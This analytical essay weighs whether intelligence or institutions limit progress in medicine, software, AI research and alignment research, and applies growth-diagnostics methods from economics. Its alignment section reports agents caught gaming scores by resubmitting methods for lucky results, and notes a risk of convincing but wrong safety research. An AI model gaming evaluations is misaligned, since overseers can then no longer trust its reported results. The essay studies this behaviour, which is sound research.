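People who expect AI to speed up medicine can argue that trials cost so much because most of the drugs tested don't work. Paul and colleagues estimated that putting one drug through trials costs $15 million for Phase I, $40 million for Phase II and $150 million for Phase III. At those costs and BIO's failure rates, a company would spend about $740 million on trials for each approved drug. If twice as many drugs passed Phase II, it would spend about $510 million. If AI could recognise every future failure before Phase I, the company would spend $205 million.

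Even with perfect prediction, each successful drug would spend about nine years in trials. That time would fall only if drugs worked so well that smaller or shorter trials could prove it, as Amodei expects, or if regulators trusted the predictions enough to ask for less evidence.

Better prediction is already possible to some extent. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked their target to the disease. At the drug company AstraZeneca, the share of candidate drugs that made it through Phase III rose from 4% in the late 2000s to 19% between 2012 and 2016. The company had started to demand better evidence about each target. It had also stopped encouraging teams to push as many drugs forward as possible, so its scientists had less reason to ignore that evidence.

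### Three pieces of evidence for an institutional bottleneck

Teslo cites *Eroom's law*, the observation that the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research fell for decades. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, which describes how computer chips keep improving. Jack Scannell and colleagues, who named Eroom's law in 2012, calculated that the number of drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar had halved about every nine years since 1950. Scientific tools improved enormously over the same period, so Teslo concludes that medicine didn't lack raw capability.

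That conclusion is too strong. Scannell and colleagues blamed cautious regulators, but they also pointed out that each new drug has to improve on all the existing ones, which gets harder as old drugs become cheap and good. They also suspected that companies had come to rely on testing huge numbers of molecules quickly. Faster testing doesn't help a company choose the right protein to test molecules against. Eroom's law shows that faster tools weren't enough, and it could have arisen partly from a lack of understanding. The decline has eased in recent years. Teslo credits this partly to better prediction, for instance through genetics, and partly to more work on cancers and rare diseases, for which regulators often ask for less evidence.

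Teslo's example of KJ Muldoon is more convincing. He was born in 2024 with a rare genetic disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood. A team in Philadelphia designed a gene-editing treatment for his particular mutation and gave him the first dose about six months later. The FDA took about a week to allow it. Teslo writes that the team now has all the scientific knowledge it needs but still can't easily repeat this for the next child because manufacturing costs too much, which she attributes partly to regulatory requirements.

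A cleverer designer would help little here, since the team already knows how to design the treatment. The rules probably matter a lot, because a company can't afford a full set of new-drug tests for each mutation. In November 2025 FDA leaders outlined a way to approve such treatments based on evidence from a few patients. But KJ's disease affects the liver, one of the easiest organs to reach with gene editing. For a child whose disease affects the brain, scientists may still lack a way to deliver the treatment, a problem that easier approval wouldn't solve.

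Teslo also points to China, whose biotechnology companies now account for more than half of the licensing deals made by large Western drug companies, up from none a decade ago. In 2018 China's regulator began letting companies start a trial if it hadn't objected within 60 working days. Before that, they had often waited more than a year. However, Chinese companies also benefited from returning scientists, government money and lower wages, and many of their drugs improve on ideas that other companies had already tested. So China's rise is decent evidence that faster trials help companies compete, but weaker evidence about how many entirely new kinds of treatment faster trials would produce.

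Shorter trials seem to attract research. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found in 2015 that companies invest less in treating cancers whose patients live longer, because it takes more years to show that a drug extends their lives. A regulator can shorten the wait by accepting an earlier sign, such as a change in the blood, but should do so only if somebody knows that the sign predicts survival. Knowing which signs predict survival can therefore save time that seems to depend only on biology, once regulators accept those signs.

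Trials also produce knowledge. Teslo argues that data from people are irreplaceable for training better models, so a country that runs few trials will have less data to train its AI on.

### The Covid-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Moderna and its US government partners settled on a vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, Phase III began on 27 July, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 18 December. It took 342 days to get from the sequence to authorisation, and design took two of them, so faster design could have saved less than 1% of the time.

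Several of the usual delays shrank or disappeared. Companies prepared each phase before the previous one had finished. The American government paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators read the data as it arrived. Somebody had to accept the risk of wasting billions of dollars, but none of this required a cleverer vaccine.

Other delays remained. Volunteers needed two doses several weeks apart, and the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second. The trials also had to wait for people to fall ill. In the trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine, which had more than 43,000 participants, 170 caught Covid, 162 of whom had received a placebo and 8 the vaccine. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the companies would have needed about ten times as many people, or ten times as long, to record the same number of cases.

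The two-day design also depended on years of earlier research on related viruses, which had taught scientists which protein to use and how to hold it in the right shape. A lack of knowledge has held back work on an HIV vaccine. Governments and companies have spent decades and large sums on one and have run several big trials, but none has produced a vaccine that regulators would license.

For medicine as a whole, the evidence suggests that human trials are the main bottleneck. The response to Covid showed that money and different rules can remove much of the waiting between steps. It didn't show that regulation accounts for most of the remaining time, which often depends on how quickly patients respond. The evidence also doesn't rule out the strongest rival explanation, that companies can't tell which drugs will work. AI could help with that without any change in regulation, though it would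 save more money than time.

### A company that doubled its code

Software developers don't have to wait to see how patients respond to a treatment, and most don't need a regulator's approval. So if intelligence is the bottleneck in any field outside mathematics, it should be the bottleneck in software.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The officer measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

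Some of this growth might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month. This gave a more cautious estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to hit the target, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Heavy users of AI gained the most and light users gained nothing, though heavy use may partly result from high productivity.

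The whole company now produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, 21% instead of 39%. If the company had required a person to read every pull request carefully, review would probably have become the bottleneck.

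The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after a change went in. This suggests lighter review did the company no obvious harm. But developers can reverse only the mistakes they notice, and they may notice fewer when they read less carefully. He and colleagues also couldn't measure how useful the extra code was.

AI increased output by about 44% in newer parts of the company's code. In parts from before 2022, the increase was about 12%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. AI may have helped less with the old code because old code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, but the newer code also used more modern programming languages, which may explain some of the difference.

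### Why so little of the extra code reached users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier. The table shows how much each measure of output rose for developers who used every kind of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

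| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the weak-link argument. AI writes the code, but people still decide what to include, review it and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, which makes the two even stronger complements than Jones assumed for research. In the simple formula with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 means that unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. This illustrates how 2.8 times as many commits could lead to only 1.3 times as many releases, though it isn't their prediction, because their model has several stages.

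Code review doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. Pull requests rose nearly as much as commits, and the company studied by He and colleagues accepted almost all of its extra pull requests by automating review. But that company was unusually keen on AI, and two volunteers running an open-source project may be less willing to let a machine approve changes.

Part of the gap may come from how people measure output. Counting releases can understate it, because a team that releases a new version every month may start putting twice as many features into each one. Lines of code can overstate it. A comment on an essay by Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, considers developers who spend half their time coding. If every product needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then even if coding took no time, they could make at most twice as many products, using twice as much code.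 By that reasoning, a 17-fold rise in lines must include a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

Demand could also be the limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large marketplaces they examined, but use of new apps in their first three months after launch didn't increase. A growing share of the apps attracted almost no users. Most of the extra apps may not have been good, or people may not have found the good ones yet, and the data aren't enough to tell which is true. People also have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the apps got better.

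Developers may also lack good ideas about what to build. Another commenter on Kwa's essay says they can test more product ideas with AI but find good ones about as often as before. This is only one person's impression, but it fits the figures from the app marketplaces.

The software evidence clearly favours a bottleneck other than writing code, but not coordination in particular. Choosing a good product to build depends partly on judgement, so a more capable AI might do it better. If users already have all the apps they want, neither a cleverer AI nor a better organised company will get them to use many more.

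### AI research inside the laboratories

In *The jagged frontier*, its November report on *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The estimated rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

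The same company, with the same managers and rules, set both kinds of task, so the difference between 79% and 25% probably has more to do with what the agents can do than with how OpenAI is organised. Code for serving models may also depend on undocumented details of OpenAI's systems. The improvement since March points to capability too, although researchers may have learned to choose tasks that suit the agents.

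Finishing more tasks doesn't necessarily produce better models sooner. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff spent eleven weeks examining the company and tried to measure the pace of model improvement directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

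Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to produce this result. Cotra works at METR but not on that assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
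2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and have an elasticity of 1, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour must rise four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the increase may have to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. If both numbers are about right, ten times as much research labour produces twice as much progress, a drop similar in size to the one between commits and releases.

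The second step depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could more than double the rate of discovery. So if algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast, either labour substitutes for experiments more easily than that, or AI is helping researchers learn more from each experiment.

OpenAI's figures raise some doubt about the size of the gain. Grendel1209 (2026), a forum user, noticed in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI researchers' use of AI had grown about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion. But a shortage of computing power would produce the same pattern, and researchers who plan better experiments may not need to run more of them.

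Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. For AI research within a single company, the public evidence favours cognitive capability as an important bottleneck, with computing power as the main alternative. Coordination seems to matter less, perhaps because researchers at one company rarely need an outsider's consent to try an idea.

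### Can AI do the research that makes AI safe?

The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, criticises what it calls the "big" claim about automating alignment research. The claim is that a shortage of AI capability limits this research, so it will speed up as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters infer that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that automated research depends on institutional capacity, which people have to build. If building it takes years, a laboratory that waits for more capable AI before starting will be too late.

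*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In this study, AI agents tried to fix ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattering users by agreeing with them. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip. Before trying again, the agents could see a method's scores on three to five tests of the fault, as well as other agents' results.

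The scoring made it hard to do well by improving on one test alone. The researchers measured how much each method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on each test, then took the geometric mean across tests. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and 1% on a third would have an average of 60% but a geometric mean of 20%. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

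For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven faults where human researchers had offered ideas, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

The comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, whereas the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. A fairer test would give people the same feedback. Still, giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, which suggests that they didn't lack guidance about where to begin.

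In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72%.

So cheap machine intelligence can speed up alignment work when people have already defined the fault and built good tests for it. For that kind of work, this is evidence against the position paper's claim. But the experiment also relied on institutional rules. A separate program checked every method before the agents could run it, the agents had to describe each method in writing before they saw its score, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden test. Even so, the researchers caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score.

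The rules restrained the agents but also helped them. In trials on the flattery problem, agents that couldn't read one another's results closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to supervise. Automated researchers could therefore produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a model is safe, even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. The bottleneck would then be telling good research from bad. More staff and better procedures might help find mistakes, but they wouldn't be enough if nobody knew what a correct answer looked like.

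The evidence suggests that intelligence and researchers' time are the bottleneck for fixing faults that people can already measure. For other faults, we can't yet tell whether the bottleneck is a lack of institutions or a lack of reliable ways to check the work. Nobody has given the same automated researchers a vague alignment problem under weak and strong institutions and compared the results.

### When cheap thinking overloads a shared reviewer

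Research also has to pass through systems that no single laboratory controls. Scientists in fields such as physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on arXiv, a website where anyone can read them before a journal reviews them. Its moderators check submissions for basic quality and relevance. The number of submissions was growing long before language models could help write them.

AI has made papers easier to write without increasing the number of arXiv moderators. An extra paper may help its author's career, but the burden of checking it falls on everyone who uses the site. More intelligent authors would have the same incentive to submit. Limiting the number of papers per person would restrain the most prolific authors, but the total could still rise if more people each posted one or two.

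The software company solved a similar problem by letting AI do much of the reviewing. This was easier because the company owned the code and would bear the consequences of any mistakes. arXiv could also use AI to find errors or copied text. If that worked well, the shortage would have been of moderators' time, which intelligence can relieve. But some of the extra papers may be correct, original and not very important. Somebody then has to decide how much their authors may use a shared service, and the authors may not accept an AI's decision.

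## How to state and test a bottleneck claim

In an interview, Patel told Amodei that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei speculated that once AI designs better drugs, trials will go much faster and might take one year. Teslo, who recounts the exchange, objects that the biggest barriers to progress are "rarely a lack of intelligence". All three could be right, and we can't tell how much Teslo and Amodei disagree until we know which outcome, country and decade each has in mind, and what else each expects to change.

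### What a claim needs

Anyone who makes a claim about a bottleneck should specify:

- the outcome and how to measure it, such as the number of new drugs approved each year
- the place and the people it covers
- the period
- the input that is supposed to be scarce, and its unit
- the rival input, and its unit
- what stays fixed
- how large an increase in the input they are considering

The claim then becomes a comparison of two elasticities. The elasticity of an outcome with respect to an input is the percentage by which the outcome rises when that input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. (This is not the elasticity of substitution.) If 1% more cognitive capability raises approvals by 0.2%, and 1% more trial capacity raises them by 0.6%, then trial capacity is the bottleneck.

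The answer can depend heavily on what is assumed to stay fixed. At the failure rates BIO counted, about 15 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I reach Phase III, and 8 reach the market. Suppose AI could find as many drugs as companies wanted, and all of them worked. If companies still started trials of 100 drugs a year, all 100 would reach the market, about 12 times as many as now. But all 100 would need a Phase III trial, and if hospitals could still run only 15 of those a year, 15 drugs would reach the market, just under twice as many as now.

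The size of the increase matters because returns diminish. In Benjamin Jones's model, making research machines 1% better speeds up research by about a third of 1%. If that rate held, machines 100 times as good at their present tasks would make research 4.6 times as fast. But each further 1% adds less than the last, and with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research would go only about twice as fast. The measured effect of a slightly better model therefore can't simply be scaled up to estimate the effect of superintelligence.

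The period matters for a similar reason. For measures that grow by a percentage each year, such as income per person, Jones expects a burst of AI capability to raise the growth rate more at first than later, because progress gets harder as it accumulates.

The rival input also needs to be specific, and "the FDA" is too vague. Since 1992 the agency has cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9, according to OpenAI, but trials took an average of 89.8 months in 2014–2018, up from 83.1 months in 2008–2013. Someone who blames the FDA should say whether they mean the time it spends reviewing applications or the evidence it requires.

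Calling "clinical trials" the bottleneck is also too vague. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development* (2026) lists several strains on late-stage research, including rising costs, too few staff and growing mistrust among patients. AI might do much of the staff's paperwork, but that wouldn't persuade distrustful patients to volunteer. Teslo argues in *Clinic-in-the-Loop* that better drugs require more trials and better data from them. If she is right, running more trials would also make researchers better at choosing drugs, and a claim about trial capacity should specify whether it includes that gain.

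Even with precise elasticities, a funder deciding where to spend money needs to know what each improvement costs. Suppose 1% more trial capacity raises approvals by 0.6% and costs $300 million a year, while 1% better prediction raises them by 0.3% and costs $20 million. Trial capacity is the bottleneck because it has the larger elasticity, but $100 million would raise approvals by 1.5% if spent on prediction and by only 0.2% if spent on trials.

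In this dispute, speakers should also say whether they mean intelligence in the narrow or the broad sense, so that the meaning doesn't change halfway through the argument. They should also say whether more thinking would relieve the other constraint, by what route and how fast. Instead of saying "AI will fix clinical trials", for example, a forecaster could predict that AI will find a blood test that shows within months whether a drug will extend patients' lives, that companies will spend three years confirming this, and that the FDA will take another year to accept it. On that forecast, trials won't get any shorter for the first four years, even if AI finds the test immediately. A sceptic can then dispute a particular step, for example by arguing that the FDA will take five years.

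### Two slogans written out in full

"Intelligence is not the bottleneck in medicine" could become:

> If research budgets and the FDA's standards of evidence stay the same, enrolling 1% more patients in US drug trials each year between 2027 and 2036 would increase new drug approvals by a larger percentage than making 1% fewer wrong predictions about which drugs work. "Intelligence" means the cognitive capability of the people and AI systems that choose the drugs. AI will increase enrolment by less than 2% a year, because hospitals must hire staff and patients must agree to take part.

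The 2% is only an example, and a speaker would replace it with their own estimate. A claim about discovering new biology rather than choosing among drugs would also need a different measure.

It would count against this claim if drugs chosen with AI passed Phase II twice as often as other drugs for the same diseases, and approvals rose without a rise in enrolment. AstraZeneca's improved success rate is already some evidence against it, though the company had also changed its scientists' incentives.

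The first sizeable group of AI-designed drugs is reaching Phase III this year, according to Santoro (2026). Santoro thinks AI has transformed the search for molecules but has so far added little to the costly part of drug development, where most failures happen. The first few Phase III results won't settle much. About 58% of ordinary drugs pass Phase III, so even if seven out of ten AI-designed drugs passed, ten ordinary drugs would do at least that well about a third of the time. Phase II results would be more informative, because that is where most drugs fail.

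"Superintelligence will cure most diseases in a decade" needs even more filling in:

> Suppose AI systems better than the best human researchers at every cognitive task in biomedicine come into wide use in some year. Within ten years, regulators in at least one large country will have approved treatments that cure or prevent the diseases that now cause more than half of the healthy years of life lost worldwide. Laboratories, factories and trial sites will expand in the meantime. The typical time from first trial to approval will fall to three years by the fourth year, because better drugs need smaller trials and regulators will accept the results.

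"Most diseases" could also mean most of the thousands of named diseases, many of which are rare. That would be a much harder goal, because each might need its own treatment. "Cure" could mean that a treatment exists, that a regulator has approved it or that patients are getting it. The version above requires only approval, which is easier to achieve, because a drug approved in one rich country may take many more years to reach everyone who needs it.

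We can test this forecast before its ten years are up. OpenAI puts the median clinical development time for an innovative drug at 8.3 years. If that didn't change, a drug would have to enter trials within about 20 months of the superintelligence's arrival to meet the deadline. With Amodei's one-year trials, researchers would have nine years to get a drug into trials. So if three years had passed and trials still typically took more than seven, the forecast would probably fail for any disease whose cure wasn't already in trials.

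The two rewritten claims are compatible, because the first is about a small improvement under present rules and the second is about an enormous improvement while trials and regulators change. Teslo and Amodei disagree mainly about the last sentence of each claim.

### How economists look for a country's bottleneck

Economists who advise poor countries have faced this kind of question for decades. A country may have bad roads, weak schools, expensive loans and corrupt courts, but its government can't fix them all at once. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposes that reformers first fix the constraint whose removal would directly do the most good. To find it, they start by asking whether companies invest too little because investments earn little, because investors can't keep what they earn, or because borrowing costs too much. Each answer leads to more specific questions.

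Brazil and El Salvador both had low savings, low investment and poorly educated workers, but only Brazil had too little savings to meet the demand for loans. If a lack of savings is holding a country back, its borrowers should be willing to pay a lot for a loan. In Brazil, the overnight interest rate was over 30% after inflation in the late 1990s. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates in a comparison of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks had more money than local borrowers wanted.

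The same was true of schooling. Returns on education in Brazil were about the highest in Latin America, while those in El Salvador were below the regional average. When something else limits growth, they argued, more education mostly lowers its returns. Cheap machine intelligence could have the same effect in an office where every decision waits for one manager's signature. The office would have more good analysis, but each extra piece would be worth less.

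Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, turned the approach into more general advice on finding a country's constraints. They proposed four signs that a constraint is binding:

1. People pay a high price for the scarce input, or it has a high shadow price.
2. The outcome changes when the supply of the input changes.
3. People go to a lot of trouble to get around the shortage.
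4. Those who need little of the input do better than those who need a lot.

No single sign is conclusive. *Diagnostics for Industrialisation* (Lippolis, 2022) explains that the underlying logic is Bayesian: each observation should change a prior estimate of how likely the constraint is to be binding. Suppose a hospital manager thinks there is a 40% chance that approval rules are the bottleneck to using AI. She then learns that hospitals with lighter rules use it much more. If that pattern is 80% likely when rules are the bottleneck and 30% likely when they aren't, her estimate should rise to 64%.

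### Applying the four signs to AI

Consent rarely has a market price, but we can sometimes estimate one. Suppose a plot of land with permission for a data centre sells for $10 million, and a similar plot without permission sells for $2 million. Builders are then paying up to $8 million for consent. If they would pay only $100,000 for a better building design, a shortage of cleverness isn't stopping them. But the first plot may also have a connection to the power grid, so part of the $8 million could be for that.

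The second sign requires watching what happens when the supply of an input changes. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled in a decade while approvals have stayed near 50 a year. The company, whose business depends on faster trials, concludes that clinical development is the binding constraint. That conclusion may well be true, but these figures are weaker evidence for it than they look. A drug approved this year typically entered trials about eight years ago, so most of the extra candidates haven't had time to reach the market. Some may also be close copies of existing drugs, which would not relieve a shortage of good ideas.

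Formation Bio is an example of the third sign. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the company uses AI to speed up trials. Investors would have little reason to fund it if waiting for trials cost drug companies nothing. However, Santoro notes that investors have also put billions of dollars into using AI to discover drugs, an attempt to get around a shortage of good candidates. The sign is therefore present for both inputs. To compare them, we would need to know how much time or money a company saves per dollar spent on getting around each shortage.

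Hausmann illustrates the fourth sign with animals in the Sahara. Camels, which need little water, thrive there, and hippopotamuses, which need a lot, are scarce, so a shortage of water probably limits animal life. In AI, mathematicians and programmers, who rarely need anyone's permission to use a result, have seen faster changes than hospitals. This suggests that permission is the missing input, but the pattern could equally reflect a difference in capability, because computers can check proofs and code quickly, which makes it easier to train AI on them. A better test would compare hospitals that have the same AI system for reading scans. If the system spread quickly where one manager could approve it and slowly where three committees had to, the difference would be harder to attribute to the AI.

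The economist Dani Rodrik used these animals to question surveys that ask successful firms about their main problems, because the survivors may be the ones that have learned to live with the real constraint. Hahn replied in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* that a camel living in a desert would still worry about water. He suggested distinguishing obstacles that slow existing firms from those that stop new firms from starting. A survey of hospitals that use AI could reveal the first kind of obstacle but would miss the hospitals that never got permission to try it.

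### When a shortage is not a bottleneck

An input can be rare because nobody wants more of it. *Constraints Analysis*, a guide from MCC, the American aid agency that uses this method to choose projects, gives the example of a country where banks lend little. The banks may have no money to lend, or businesses may not want loans because the roads are too bad to get goods to market. In the second case, subsidised credit wouldn't help. Similarly, a school that hardly uses AI may lack a good system, or its teachers may have no reason to want one.

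Some inputs are hard to rule out as bottlenecks. After more than a decade of such studies, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues report in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth* that it is often harder to disprove that finance is the constraint than to prove it. Every business needs money, so someone can always point to a project that lacked it. Coordination is also hard to rule out because almost every project involves some agreement, and anyone who looks will find a meeting that delayed it. The same is true of intelligence, since a cleverer plan might always have avoided the delay. Researchers can guard against this by writing down in advance what they would expect to see if the constraint were *not* binding. For example, if committees aren't the bottleneck, abolishing one should leave the number of finished projects about the same.

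MCC calls a constraint binding only if the evidence is clear and consistent, and it typically ends up with two or three. It also acknowledges that the tests don't always work well, because surveys can be biased and some inputs change too slowly for anyone to see whether growth follows them. Trust between a regulator and the public probably changes that slowly.

### Natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that changes one input for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For example, Salvadorans abroad began sending much more money home, which gave the country a large new source of savings. If a lack of savings had been holding back investment, investment should have risen. Instead, domestic savings fell by almost as much as the money from abroad rose, and total investment barely changed.

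The release of a new AI model can also help test a bottleneck claim, because many organisations get access on the same day. Suppose that in the six months after a release, teams that need one approval finish 30% more projects, and teams that need five finish 5% more. This would suggest that the extra approvals block most of the benefit, but the teams that need five may also do more dangerous work, which AI might help with less even without approvals. A researcher could partly check this by examining how the same teams responded to earlier tools that needed no approval.

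It is also easy to misjudge how much an input increased. Between 1950 and 2010, average schooling in the developing world rose from two years to seven, but incomes didn't rise as much as economists expected. This doesn't show that skill wasn't the bottleneck, because skill increased much less than schooling did. Santos and Hani point out in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that many pupils learned very little. In six of ten countries in one study, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school couldn't read a few sentences without help. Similarly, a company that buys AI subscriptions for everyone and sees no improvement hasn't shown that intelligence doesn't matter. Its staff may not use the AI, or the AI may be bad at their work despite its benchmark scores.

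A rule change, such as China's decision to let trials start sooner, can also be a natural experiment, but governments rarely change only one thing at a time.

### Changing one input on purpose

Deliberate experiments avoid some of these problems. Han's design for groups of AI agents varies the model and the rules separately, because changing both at once would not show which had been the bottleneck. An organisation could do the same by randomly assigning some offices to get better AI and others to get quicker approvals.

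But changing only one input at a time can miss the most important effect. Suppose a researcher divides 400 hospitals into four equal groups and counts the trials that each group completes in a year:

| | Ordinary contracts | Fast contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 100 | 106 |
| Better AI | 104 | 150 |

Better AI alone adds 4 trials and fast contracts alone add 6, so someone who tested each separately would conclude that neither matters much. Together they add 50, which the researcher can discover only by including the group that gets both. Growth diagnostics has a related weakness. Lippolis cites the economists Philippe Aghion and Steven Durlauf, who object that it can't handle cases where a country lacks both the supply of an input and the demand for it.

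Experiments can also exaggerate a benefit. Hospitals with fast contracts might complete more trials by recruiting patients who would otherwise have joined a trial at a nearby hospital. If every hospital got fast contracts, the total number of completed trials might hardly rise. Randomising whole regions instead of single hospitals would reduce this problem but require more money and more people's consent. No experiment with present AI can directly test a much more capable system, so forecasts about superintelligence depend on extrapolating from smaller improvements.

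Jones suggests using AI benchmarks to estimate how strong the bottlenecks are. PaperBench, for example, divides the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 separately graded parts. Researchers could vary how well someone does one kind of task, such as writing the code, and see how much the whole replication improves. This would work for research done on a computer, but it couldn't test the effect of needing agreement from patients or neighbours, because the benchmark doesn't include them.

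He also offers a quicker check, asking whether total failure at one task would ruin the result. If it would, the elasticity of substitution is no higher than 1. A drug trial with brilliant scientists and no patients produces no evidence, so scientific skill can't fully replace patients. This check doesn't show which input is currently scarce, because a trial with plenty of patients and no competent scientists would fail too.

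### What to do with a diagnosis

| Bottleneck | Forecasts | Research spending | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capability | Expect results soon after better models arrive | Fund better models and help people use them | Widen access to AI and keep rules that already work |
| Coordination | Expect results when rules, incentives or agreements change | Test new procedures, contracts and ways to verify promises | Change who decides, or compensate those who lose |
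| Both | Expect little until both improve, then possibly a jump | Fund both and test them together | Start reforms early, because they may take longer than the next model |
| Time or physical inputs | Expect results as fast as people can build, grow or measure things | Fund equipment, robots and earlier signs of success | Build ahead of demand and run steps in parallel |

The mixed case probably deserves more attention than it gets. Lippolis mentions that another economist, Francisco Rodríguez, asked why a government should remove one constraint completely instead of halving two. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and two equally scarce inputs, doubling one input raises output by 33%. Raising each by 41%, which also doubles their product, raises output by 41%. When one input is much scarcer, it makes more sense to concentrate on that one.

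A wrong diagnosis can do harm as well as waste money. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco warn that removing one distortion can make another worse. Suppose a regulator decides that its rules are the bottleneck in medicine and asks for half as much evidence. If the real problem is that companies can't tell which drugs work, more useless drugs will reach patients. The opposite mistake is to buy AI for an agency whose real problem is a shortage of people with the authority to decide. Its staff will write more proposals, and the queue for decisions will get longer.

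A correct diagnosis can also go out of date. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, despite weak institutions, until a banking crisis stopped it in 2002. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco think that its weak institutions did more harm as the economy grew. A company might likewise try an AI system with ten enthusiastic employees and find that only the model's ability limits what they achieve. When it extends the system to 10,000 people, it might then find that their managers can't agree on who is responsible for the system's mistakes.
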